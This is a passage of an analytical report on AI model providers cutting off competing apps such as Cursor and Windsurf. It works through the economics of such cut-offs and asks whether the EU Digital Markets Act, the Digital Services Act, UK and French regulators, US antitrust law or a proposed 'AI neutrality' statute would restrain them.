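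Cursor was well placed to withstand the threat. In July it had released Grok 4.5 jointly with its new owner's AI business, and the model was available on every plan. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that Anthropic would increase the computing capacity behind Claude in Cursor. Anthropic had blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor in January, yet it was now offering more capacity to a product that xAI's owner had bought. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, and a provider may be more lenient towards a rival that supplies something it needs.

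Cursor had also spent months preparing for a break with a provider. Amplifying's profile of the company reports that the growth of Claude Code prompted Cursor to step up work on its own models in January 2026. Cursor built them on open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and says it did more than 85% of the work behind its May version, Composer 2.5. An app with a few dozen customers could also use Moonshot's models, but could not afford to do that much work on them.

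### When a cut-off pays

A provider that withdraws its model from a competing app gives up the profit on those sales in the hope of winning the app's users. If the provider earns m per user each month from selling the model to the app, and M per user of its own app, withdrawing the model is profitable when the share of the competing app's users who switch to the provider's app exceeds m ÷ M. Besanson's condition for slowing competitors down compares the same gain and loss, but a provider that withdraws its model loses all of the app's business at once.

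If an app has 1,000 users, m is $10 and M is $40, the provider earns $10,000 a month from the app and the threshold is 25%. If the app switches to another model and 10% of its users move to the provider, the provider earns $4,000 a month, which is $6,000 less than before. If 40% move, it earns $16,000, which is $6,000 more. The number of users affects the size of the gain or loss but not the threshold.

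| What happens after the cut-off | The provider's monthly profit | Change from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of users move to the provider | $4,000 | –$6,000 |
| 25% move | $10,000 | none |
| 40% move | $16,000 | +$6,000 |
| 10% move, and the provider can sell the freed capacity to others | $11,200 | +$1,200 |

In the last row, the provider has no spare computing capacity. Each user takes up the same amount of capacity, and the provider could make a profit of $8 by selling that amount to other customers who are waiting for it. The 100 users who move are worth $4,000, and the capacity freed by the other 900 brings in $7,200. The threshold falls from 25% to about 6% because the provider gives up very little by refusing the app.

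Anthropic said it was short of capacity when it cut off Windsurf. A shortage can be a real reason for a cut-off, and it can also let a provider harm a rival with little loss to itself. A provider that has to turn some customers away will naturally turn away the ones it likes least.

The provider also loses less if it allows people to use their own accounts. If 10% of users move to the provider's app and another 30% connect their own accounts to the competing app, the provider earns $4,000 from the first group and $3,000 from the second, leaving it $3,000 worse off instead of $6,000.

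A cut-off can cost the provider much more if other apps also react. Suppose the provider also earns $200,000 a month from selling its model to other apps, and they move 5% of their work to competitors. The provider loses $10,000 a month, more than the $6,000 it gained when 40% of the first app's users moved. The loss would be small if the other apps thought they were safe, for example because no rival laboratory was about to buy them. A provider that gives a narrow reason for a cut-off and keeps to it therefore loses less business than one that seems to cut off any competitor.

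Anthropic's relationship with Cursor shows how a customer's size can protect it from losing access. Amplifying cites a report that Cursor at one point accounted for 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. Even if the true figure was half that, cutting off Cursor could have cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue if Cursor's users had not moved to Anthropic's own products. By June 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearly $50 billion, after growing fivefold in five months. Cursor's spending was probably a much smaller share of that, so Anthropic could better afford to lose it.

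The threshold also depends on what else the app can offer. When OpenAI announced its withdrawal, customers could still use Claude or Grok in Cursor. Those who liked Cursor had little reason to leave for Codex, so OpenAI would probably have lost money by withdrawing. If all the leading providers had left at about the same time, many more users would have moved. Quinn Slack, who runs the coding start-up Amp and is a longtime customer of Anthropic, told The Information that a single winner among model providers could push its customers around.

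This arithmetic does not explain why Anthropic cut off OpenAI and xAI. Their staff bought very little Claude compared with the customers of a popular app, and few of them would have switched to Anthropic's products. Anthropic could instead hope to delay its rivals' next models, and that delay might be worth a great deal even if no customers switched.

### Telling the reasons apart

Providers have cited security, the copying of models and scarce capacity as reasons for restricting access. Their customers usually suspect that the motive is rivalry. A provider can have more than one reason and will tend to give the one that sounds best, so its conduct is more useful evidence of its motives than its statements.

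| Reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The provider limits the same tasks for every customer and in its own products | Its own app keeps the unrestricted model |
| Copying of models | Usage records show a customer collecting answers in bulk, and access returns after better safeguards | The provider restricts customers that train no models |
| Scarce capacity | The provider also rations or raises prices for customers that do not compete with it | Access returns after a change of owner, with no new capacity |
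| Rivalry | Restrictions begin when the provider launches a competing product, and similar customers that do not compete keep their access | Direct competitors keep their access on the same terms |

Providers hold most of the evidence on this question. Only Anthropic knows how much unused capacity it had on the day it cut off Windsurf, and only OpenAI can check whether a customer's requests look like an attempt to copy its model. These records contain other customers' private data, so a provider could not simply publish them. An independent auditor could inspect them and report whether the provider treated similar customers alike.

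Another test is whether a milder measure would have worked. OpenAI first planned to leave Cursor altogether and later accepted stronger rules on the use of its output. The full withdrawal was unnecessary if those rules were available in August, but a temporary restriction was easier to justify if they depended on technical work that the companies finished only in December.

Letting developers connect their own accounts fits poorly with the copying explanation, because Cursor's software would still have handled OpenAI's answers and SpaceX might still have been able to collect them. OpenAI could reply that it would have had a separate contract with each developer and could have spotted accounts used to request suspicious numbers of answers. The measure would have made copying harder but would not have prevented it.

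The known cases probably leave out those that best support the gatekeeper argument. Windsurf and Cursor were prominent companies whose complaints made the news. A small app might not have noticed a month of slow answers, or might have kept quiet for fear of losing its supplier. Even so, there is no public case of a provider cutting off an independent app simply because it competed with the provider's own app. The closest cases are Anthropic's limits on subscriptions, which still let outside tools buy Claude at a higher price.

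### Competing without cutting anyone off

A provider can hurt a customer without restricting its access to the model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners a few weeks before it launched Claude Design in April 2026. Just before the launch, Anthropic added so many features that Claude Design competed directly with the two companies' products. Figma withdrew from the partnership, and Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, left Figma's board.

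Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, said that Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications". Figma's shares fell about 7% on the day of the launch. Figma's complaint is about trust, not access to Anthropic's models. A company that works with a provider before a launch may show the provider which features customers want, and a board member learns much more. No one has shown that Anthropic used confidential information from Figma.

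Investors had already reacted to Anthropic's entry into legal and financial work. On 3 February 2026, after it released the legal tool for Claude Cowork, shares fell in three publishers that sell software and information to lawyers. Thomson Reuters lost almost 16%, RELX about 14% and Wolters Kluwer about 13%. Brookings thought the sell-off was probably an overreaction, because most law firms and banks would still want an outside supplier to check the software they use for important work.

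A company's share price can fall sharply even if it loses no customers. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year for its owners, and investors want a return of 10%. If they expect profits to grow 6% a year, the company is worth $1 billion ÷ (0.10 – 0.06), or $25 billion. If they lower their forecast to 5%, it is worth $20 billion. The shares fall by a fifth although this year's profit has not changed.

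The companies were still growing when their share prices fell. Two days after the fall, Thomson Reuters forecast that its sales would grow by 7.5% to 8% in 2026, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, compared with 7% in 2025. RELX reported growth of about 7% for 2025. These results came too early to reflect Anthropic's new tools, but they show that the companies were not already losing business to AI.

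Part of the fall reversed within weeks. On 24 February Anthropic named Thomson Reuters among the companies whose products would work with Claude, and Thomson Reuters shares rose about 11% that day. Investors seem to have decided that the company might sell through Claude as well as compete with it. That would make it more like the hotels and booking services that work with ChatGPT, with the advantage that lawyers cannot easily replace its collection of cases and commentary.

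## Does European platform law cover AI assistants?

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission has not designated any AI assistant as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The law does not mention generative AI, because legislators adopted it in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its categories could cover much of what ChatGPT now does, but none of them clearly fits the sale of access to a model, so they do little for an independent app such as Windsurf.

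### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) applies only to companies that provide a core platform service from a closed list of ten: search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, online advertising, and online intermediation services such as marketplaces and app stores. A company that offers none of these cannot be a gatekeeper under the Act, however much power it has.

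Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that offers a core platform service becomes a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, its service is an important gateway between businesses and users, and its position is entrenched or soon will be. These conditions are hard to judge, so the law presumes that a company meets them once it reaches certain numbers. It must have had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it must offer the service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU in each of the last three years.

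A company that reaches all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company's duties begin six months after designation.

A company can try to rebut the presumption. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the Commission had received 15 such requests by April 2026. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated the other five further. Google and Microsoft succeeded with Gmail and Outlook.com, partly because email runs on open standards.

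The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, but it must first investigate whether the company meets the underlying conditions. It may consider network effects, data advantages, switching costs and links with the company's other businesses. It designated the iPad's operating system this way in 2024, and in November 2025 it opened similar investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported that draft decisions were ready, but the Commission had not adopted them by 6 December.

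### Virtual assistant, search engine or neither

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that "can process demands, tasks or questions" and, based on these, "provides access to other services or controls connected physical devices". ChatGPT plainly meets the first half of this definition, but whether it meets the second is disputed.

On a narrow reading, the definition describes products such as Alexa and Siri, which people use to start a song or turn on a light. A chatbot mostly writes its own answers. The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise describes virtual assistants as intermediaries and chatbots as services that converse or complete limited tasks.

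But Hogan Lovells also thinks the classification should depend on what a service does in practice, and ChatGPT now does more than converse. It books tables through OpenTable, and its agent Dots can act in thousands of other applications. The definition of a virtual assistant does not require most requests to lead to another service, so today's ChatGPT appears to meet it, although the 2022 version would not have. This broad reading needs a limit, because if merely showing a link counted as providing access to another service, every search engine would also be a virtual assistant and the separate categories would have little purpose.

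ChatGPT's web search fits the search-engine category more easily. The DMA borrows its definition from an earlier EU regulation, which describes a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The DMA also counts "a direct answer" as a search result, so it does not matter that ChatGPT writes a paragraph instead of listing links.

Neither category fits when ChatGPT rewrites an email using only its model. The DMA requires a company to treat services that it offers together as distinct if they belong to different categories or serve different purposes. The Commission could therefore list ChatGPT's search and its links to outside services separately, without listing the rest. It could perhaps also treat the plugin directory as an intermediation service, as it does app stores. In *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, Göhsl (2025) is more doubtful and considers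 it "by no means certain" that the law applies to AI agents at all.

### Running the numbers on ChatGPT

The choice of category matters because each has its own way of counting business users.

| Threshold | ChatGPT as a search engine | ChatGPT as a virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Company worth at least €75 billion | Met | Met |
| 45 million monthly users in the EU | Met | Almost certainly met |
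| 10,000 business users a year in the EU | Almost certainly met | Probably not met |
| User numbers reached three years in a row | Not before the end of 2027 | Not met |

Investors valued OpenAI at well over €75 billion throughout 2025, so it meets the financial threshold regardless of its EU turnover. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search, more than three times the user threshold. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT without searching, so the total for ChatGPT must be higher.

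A search engine's business users are the companies whose websites are in its index. Any general search service should include 10,000 European businesses. OpenAI might dispute which index counts, since ChatGPT search drew partly on outside search providers when it launched, but the Commission would probably not be persuaded.

For a virtual assistant, the business users are developers who make their software accessible through it. Dots can reach a little over 4,000 applications through plugins, which would be less than half the threshold of 10,000 even if a different European company had made each one. OpenTable would count as one developer at most, and the restaurants that take bookings through it would not count. OpenAI might reach the threshold if the Commission also counted businesses that make GPTs or offer MCP connectors outside the directory.

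ChatGPT is therefore closest to the thresholds as a search engine, although its links to outside services are what make it resemble Facebook's platform.

The three-year condition delays designation even there. OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search to free users only in December 2024, so 2025 is the first year that could count. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EC Assesses ChatGPT for DSA's Toughest Compliance Tier*, citing Reuters, reports an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2025. If ChatGPT stays above the threshold, the third qualifying year would end in December 2027. OpenAI would then have until the end of February 2028 to notify the Commission, which could take until May to designate it, and the duties would begin around November 2028.

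An investigation that doesn't rely on the thresholds might not be much faster. The Commission aims to finish one within 12 months. If it opened one in January 2027 and took the full 12 months, the duties would begin in July 2028. If it took about eight months, as the iPad case did, they would begin around March 2028. By then the market could look very different, given how quickly ChatGPT's lead has shrunk.

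OpenAI could also contest a designation. Its more plausible argument would be that customers find hotels and shops by other routes. It could also argue, as Google did with Gmail, that its connectors run on an open standard, MCP, and work with rival assistants. That argument is weaker because anyone can send a message to a Gmail address without joining Gmail, whereas OpenAI decides which plugins to admit and when ChatGPT uses them.

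### What a designation would change

Some of the DMA's duties apply to every designated service and others only to certain categories.

| Duty | Search engine | Virtual assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Not to rank its own services above similar ones | Yes | Yes |
| To give businesses real-time data on how customers use their products through the service | Yes | Yes |
| To let users move their data elsewhere, free and in real time | Yes | Yes |
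| Not to require businesses to use its payment service | Yes | Yes |
| To publish fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms of access | Yes | No |
| To share search data with rival search engines | Yes | No |
| To give outside services free use of the features its own services use | Only in part | Yes |

The ranking rule suits assistants unusually well because the DMA's definition of ranking applies even when a service presents only one result. If a traveller asks for a weekend in Lisbon and receives a single itinerary, that counts as a ranking. The data rule would address OpenAI's partners' complaint that they learn little about how people use their apps. Users could transfer what they had told ChatGPT and the data their activity had generated, though the text does not clearly cover what ChatGPT had inferred about their tastes.

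The rules would do less about fees. A hotel that thought OpenAI's commission too high could rely on the duty to offer fair terms only if the European Commission had listed ChatGPT as a search engine. If it had listed ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, OpenAI would have to let outside services connect for free, but it is unclear whether that would rule out a commission on each booking. If it listed the directory as an intermediation service, OpenAI could no longer stop companies from offering lower prices on their own sites, which its ban on surcharges for ChatGPT users comes close to doing.

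The search-data duty could backfire. A gatekeeper has to share its search data with any other company that runs a search engine, and the law does not exclude Google, so OpenAI might have to supply the company that dominates search. The Commission can reduce this risk by imposing only some of the duties on a company whose position is not yet entrenched. It has never used that option, but ChatGPT would be a natural candidate.

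These rules would not have helped Windsurf when Anthropic cut its supply of Claude. Windsurf used Anthropic as a supplier, not as a route to customers, and foundation models are not on the list of services the rules cover.

### The 2026 review

The DMA requires the European Commission to review the law, including its list of services, every three years. In its first review, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925*, published on 28 April 2026, the Commission concluded that the law was "fit for purpose" and proposed no amendment. It added no category for generative AI but promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants.

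Companies and other groups that answered the Commission's consultation on AI disagreed about what the Commission should do. Many wanted strict enforcement of the existing rules, especially those that open phones and search data to AI companies. Many others wanted a new category for models and chatbots, or a definition of search engines that explicitly covers them. A smaller group, which included gatekeepers and their affiliates, argued that competition in AI was strong and that rules would be premature. The Commission's staff wrote that parts of the AI industry share features with earlier digital markets, such as economies of scale and the ability to connect many businesses with many users.

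Some respondents also thought three years was too long to wait in a market changing as quickly as AI. The Commission kept the condition, arguing that it can use investigations to designate companies that don't meet the thresholds. This works only if the Commission opens such an investigation, and it has announced none for an assistant. No company had notified it that a virtual assistant met the thresholds either, which is unsurprising given how the law counts business users.

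The European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, distinguishes AI built into a designated service, which the DMA already covers, from a separate AI service, which may need its own designation. Google must therefore obey the DMA when it puts AI answers at the top of Google Search, while OpenAI has no DMA duties for similar answers in ChatGPT. This difference makes sense while Google's position in search is much stronger than OpenAI's, but it will be harder to defend if people move their searches to ChatGPT.

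The European Parliament also focused on companies that are already gatekeepers. In its resolution of 30 April, *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), it called AI search and assistant tools "new gateways to information, commerce and digital services". Its examples included Gemini, Siri and Copilot, but not ChatGPT or Claude. It opposed reopening the law's scope unless enforcement gaps or major market changes clearly justified it. This was more cautious than its earlier position. By February 2024, Parliament had called for the DMA to include generative AI, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Generative AI and the Digital Markets Act on the Rocks* (2024).

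The Commission has since been gathering figures on how many people use AI assistants. Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*, reported on 4 June that large technology companies were giving EU officials these figures. Crofts named Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that run assistants. The figures are not public.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

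On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA sets rules on illegal content and other risks to the public, and its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly EU users. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated in this way, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

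OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, for example to elections, public health and children. It must also pay for independent audits, publish reports, give researchers access to data and keep a public record of the advertisements it shows. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the requirement to keep an advertising record comes just after OpenAI announced it would open advertising in ChatGPT to companies across Europe.

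The DSA is meant to make very large services deal with harm they may cause to the public, and a service can cause such harm even in a highly competitive market. Whether the DSA applies to ChatGPT therefore does not depend on whether businesses rely on ChatGPT or whether its position will last. The DSA also does not limit what OpenAI may charge a hotel or require it to treat rival services equally.

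The Digital Services Act (DSA) could produce evidence about market power. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites news sources, because the DSA names threats to media pluralism as a risk. Outside researchers can request data to study the same question, and a news publisher could learn from their work whether ChatGPT sends readers to some outlets and ignores others. A similar study for a hotel chain would be harder to get, because researchers have to connect their requests to the public risks in the law.

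It is also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) that the designation covers the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine see no clear separation in the decision, and think the chat function might count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. In *Between search and platform* (2026), Lorente and Gardhouse treat ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform.

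Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) "no longer looks far-fetched" now that the Commission has called ChatGPT a search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The two laws define search engines very similarly, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that ChatGPT's search qualifies under one but not the other. OpenAI also supplied the figure of 159.1 million users itself. The DSA decision therefore settles much of the dispute over the category and the user threshold.

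Having 159 million users shows that many people search with ChatGPT, but not that it is an important gateway for businesses or that its position will last. Vermeulen and Lemoine accept that the DMA's test is more demanding. The user count also doesn't show that businesses would lose many customers without ChatGPT. OpenAI's partners reported little traffic in early 2026, which suggests that most would not have lost many then. The Commission would need newer evidence, such as the share of European businesses' bookings and sales that comes through ChatGPT.

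### Stretch the list or add to it

Friso Bostoen and Jan Krämer are the best-known defenders of the existing list. In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025), written for the Brussels research centre CERRE, they find "no significant gaps" in the law's scope regarding the foreclosure of AI agents. They think the most likely bottleneck is the phone's operating system. The Commission has already designated Google's and Apple's operating systems, and it used the resulting powers in its decision on Android.

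The list would also let the Commission impose more obligations on a company that controls both a phone and an assistant. If the Commission designated Gemini as a virtual assistant, Google would have to show Android users a choice of assistants the first time they used it.

Bostoen and Krämer study how existing platforms might shut out agents, and their conclusion is well supported for that problem, but it does not show that the law can restrain an agent's own provider. They also limit their view of foundation models to the market in 2025. They accept that the law's list does not include these models, and think it is enough that it includes cloud computing, which model developers need.

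By contrast, *Integration of Generative AI in the Digital Markets Act* (2024) argues for making generative AI a separate category in the law. The law may cover generative AI that a gatekeeper builds into a listed service, but according to the paper, this would probably give only limited protection. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) had already argued for naming generative AI in the list.

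Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act* gives an example from Ayşe Gizem Yaşar, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, and colleagues. The Act bars gatekeepers from forcing people to sign up for one core platform service in order to use another. If Google made people register for Gemini before using YouTube, the ban would apply only if Gemini were itself a core platform service. The Commission could close this gap by designating Gemini as a virtual assistant, so the example shows a need to classify assistants more than to create a new category.

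The case for a new category is stronger for independent apps, because no reading of "virtual assistant" covers a company that sells model access to Cursor. A category for chatbots would not cover such a company either. A category for models would need its own way of counting users, because Anthropic, which has the largest share of API spending by Menlo's estimate, reaches many people only through other companies' apps. The law could count everyone who uses an app that runs on Claude, but Anthropic may not know how many people that is.

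AI is also difficult to define, which Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* gives as one reason it is not on the list. A definition that named chatbots might soon be as dated as one written around Alexa, and one broad enough to cover any use of AI would include nearly all software.

Adding a category would also take time, because Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law. The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, and the first gatekeepers had to comply in March 2024. An amendment might go faster, but a company designated under a new category would still have six months to comply. Testing the existing categories on ChatGPT would take less time, and a failed attempt would demonstrate the gap that Parliament wants to see before it reopens the law. Testing is therefore the better first step for assistants, though it would achieve nothing for models.

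### Britain and France

Britain has avoided the problem of a closed list by letting its regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), define the digital activities it regulates. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in such an activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, and turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. The CMA then writes rules for that company instead of applying a standard set.

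The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. The CMA included Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, which answer searches with generated text, but left out the Gemini assistant and said it would keep that decision under review. In January 2026 it proposed rules on fair ranking and on publishers' control over the use of their content in Google's AI answers.

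British law could cover model providers more easily than the DMA could, because the CMA could define the supply of models to software companies as an activity. The turnover test may not exempt the largest providers for long. Anthropic's annualised revenue was well above £25 billion in June 2026, though its revenue over a full year was lower. The CMA would still have to show that a provider's power was entrenched, which would be difficult because the leading model changes often.

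In January 2026 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry on its own initiative into conversational agents such as ChatGPT, covering matters such as advertising in their answers and their growing role in online shopping. Such inquiries end in an opinion, which can recommend changes but cannot impose fines or order a company to do anything. The authority can use what it learns to open a case under competition law, where it would have to prove that a company had abused a dominant position.

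## Would US antitrust law or a neutrality rule prevent discrimination?

US antitrust law has no list of gatekeepers. A software company that lost access to a model would have to sue the model's provider, most likely under the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it illegal to monopolise a market but not to have a monopoly. The company would have to prove that the provider has monopoly power and that its refusal to give access was one of the few kinds that courts treat as unlawful.

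### Proving monopoly power

Courts usually infer monopoly power from a large share of a market that is hard to enter. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little, and lawyers still use these figures as a rough guide. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model APIs at the end of 2025, with two strong competitors behind it.

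The software company would therefore argue for a narrower market, such as models good enough for coding agents. Economists test this by asking whether a single company selling all of those models could profitably raise the price by about 5%. Suppose apps pay $100 for an amount of use that costs $60 to supply. A price of $105 raises the profit from $40 to $45, so the increase is profitable if the seller loses less than about 11% of its sales. If it would lose more than that to cheaper models, the market must include those models too, which makes the provider's share smaller.

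Even a narrow market may have several strong sellers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that the three largest models hold 86% of the AI coding market. US courts judge each company's power separately, so a large combined share does not make the three leaders a monopolist. If all three refused to supply the same legal app, the app's maker would have to prove that they had agreed to do so, and would probably lose if each had decided on its own.

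A "serial monopoly", in which providers take turns in the lead, is also hard to prove in court because judges look for lasting power. A four-month lead may end before the software company files its complaint. A private company suing for damages can at least rely on power the provider used to have, which the FTC could not do in its case against Meta.

### When a seller must keep a customer

As Judge Boasberg noted in the Facebook case, even a monopolist may generally refuse to deal with a competitor. The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. It then ended the joint ticket and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets for its three mountains, even at the full public price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years.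 The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and annoyed its own customers to weaken a smaller rival, without a good business reason.

The Supreme Court kept this exception narrow in *Trinko* (2004). A federal law required Verizon, a telephone company, to share its network with competitors, and Verizon had been slow to fill their orders. The Court held that this did not break antitrust law. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily, so its reluctance did not suggest that it was giving up profit to harm competitors. The justices described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. They worried that forced sharing would discourage companies from building valuable things and require judges to set prices and terms.

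Windsurf's case would resemble *Aspen Skiing* more than *Trinko*. Anthropic had chosen to sell Claude to Windsurf, still sold it to the public, and turned down an offer to pay for all of the capacity. Anthropic could reply that it gave up no profit because it was short of capacity and sold what it had to someone else. But a court would consider these arguments only if Windsurf first proved that Anthropic had monopoly power.

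US law protects an app even less when its model provider raises prices. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them so much for wholesale access, and its own retail customers so little, that they could not compete. The Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell to its rivals also has no duty to leave them a profit margin. Anthropic's discounted subscriptions for Claude Code would probably survive the same challenge, because the maker of an outside tool would have to show that Anthropic sold them below cost and could later recover its losses.

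### The European tests

In the EU, a dominant company may not abuse its position, and courts have found dominance at lower market shares than in the United States. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice held that a banana supplier with 40% to 45% of the market was dominant and had broken the law by cutting off a Danish distributor for taking part in a competitor's advertising campaign. Anthropic similarly cut Windsurf's supply because Windsurf seemed about to join OpenAI. But United Brands was several times larger than its nearest competitor, while OpenAI's share of API spending is about two-thirds of Anthropic's.

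A company that asks for access it has never had usually faces a stricter test, from *Bronner* (1998). An Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice required the newspaper to show that refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from it, that the refusal had no objective justification, and that the network had no actual or potential substitute. The newspaper could use the post or sell through shops, so it had no right to the network. An app that could use another provider's model would fail the test for the same reason.

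The Court of Justice relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make Android Auto work with an Italian app for finding and booking charging points. The Court held that if a dominant company built a platform for others to use as well as itself, refusing access can be unlawful even when the app could survive without it, as long as access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The company can still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it may have to adapt the platform within a reasonable time, possibly for a fee.

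A model provider that sells API access has opened its model to others, so the Android Auto test should apply. The app's maker would still have to prove that the provider is dominant, but it could win without showing that every other model is useless for its app.

In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets*, Zapata Sevilla had argued six months earlier for a strict standard for granting access. On this view, large technology companies have real monopolies in their original markets but compete hard for new ones such as AI, so generous access rights could discourage the investment that makes the new markets competitive. Zapata Sevilla expects access problems mainly with the most capable general models, and none where an app has a workable alternative. The Android Auto ruling leaves courts less room for this approach, except where the provider is not dominant.

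### What US authorities have done

The most relevant official study concerns the cloud companies that supply computing power to model developers. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. The cloud companies received rights to a share of the AI developers' revenue and, in some cases, to be consulted on their decisions. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

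A court has already restricted how Google distributes Gemini, but in a case about search. After finding that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, Judge Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google could not sign exclusive deals to distribute the Gemini app. Google also cannot require phone makers to install Gemini in exchange for its app store, or tie payments for Gemini to payments for search. It may still pay for placement, but a later order limited those contracts to one year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies.

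These remedies help rival assistants reach users, but they don't help an app that runs on Gemini's model. They also came almost five years after the government sued, and both sides have appealed.

The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, but over the risks their products pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that it expected to demand information within weeks. (METR is a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models.)

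Other inquiries are closer to competition policy but concern chips and open models. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes a reported FTC investigation of Arm, which licenses chip designs to companies it also competes with. The Justice Department is asking about Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, where many developers download open models. That deal matters to independent apps because open models are their main protection against closed providers. No US authority has announced an inquiry into how model providers treat the apps that depend on them.

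### The neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality*, by Ramzanali and Rajan, instead proposes a new law and includes a draft of it. The law would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers of a foundation model. The ban would cover prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and which versions of a model customers can use. Unlike an antitrust plaintiff, an app's maker would not have to prove that the provider had market power.

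The draft also bans specific practices. When computing capacity is short, a provider may not favour companies it owns, has invested in or partners with. It may not charge customers for switching or for using several models, or use an app's confidential business information to compete with that app. It must publish its prices and its policies on refusing service and who gets priority.

Parts of the draft are too broad. Its definition of a foundation model includes almost any AI that uses statistical methods to turn inputs into outputs, so it could cover a small company's spam filter. The draft has no size threshold, so even a new model developer could not reward its first investor with faster service, though doing so might help it compete with OpenAI. The ban on bundling model access with a product that isn't needed to use the model might also outlaw a monthly subscription that combines Claude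 with Claude Code.

The draft rule leaves "unreasonable" and "similarly situated" undefined. A provider could charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers did not discriminate unreasonably. Ramzanali and Rajan want the rule to cover the provider's own apps, but the text refers to "customers" that the provider owns. Claude Code is an Anthropic product, not a separate company that buys from Anthropic, so a court might decide that it is not a customer.

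The exceptions let a provider refuse companies that are controlled by foreign adversaries, on US sanctions lists, or identified by the government as security risks. They also protect anyone obeying another law or a court order. The clause on fraud and security incidents is faulty. Read literally, it means that the law doesn't require providers to protect against them, but the paper makes clear that the law should allow providers to do so.

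Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the law, suggesting the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new agency, perhaps alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits. They prefer a law to an FTC regulation, which they expect companies to challenge in court. They have reason to expect this, since a federal court struck down the FTC's ban on employment non-compete clauses in 2024 after finding that the agency lacked the power to make such rules.

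### From railways to net neutrality

The draft takes its main clause from the Communications Act of 1934, which barred telephone companies from unreasonable discrimination. Railways had similar duties from 1887, and Ramzanali and Rajan trace the idea to fourteenth-century English courts that made innkeepers accept travellers. Businesses with such duties are called common carriers. Regulators gave "unreasonable" a usable meaning for these businesses by reviewing published prices and deciding complaints over many years. Model providers change their products every few months, so a regulator would have far less time to build up such a body of decisions.

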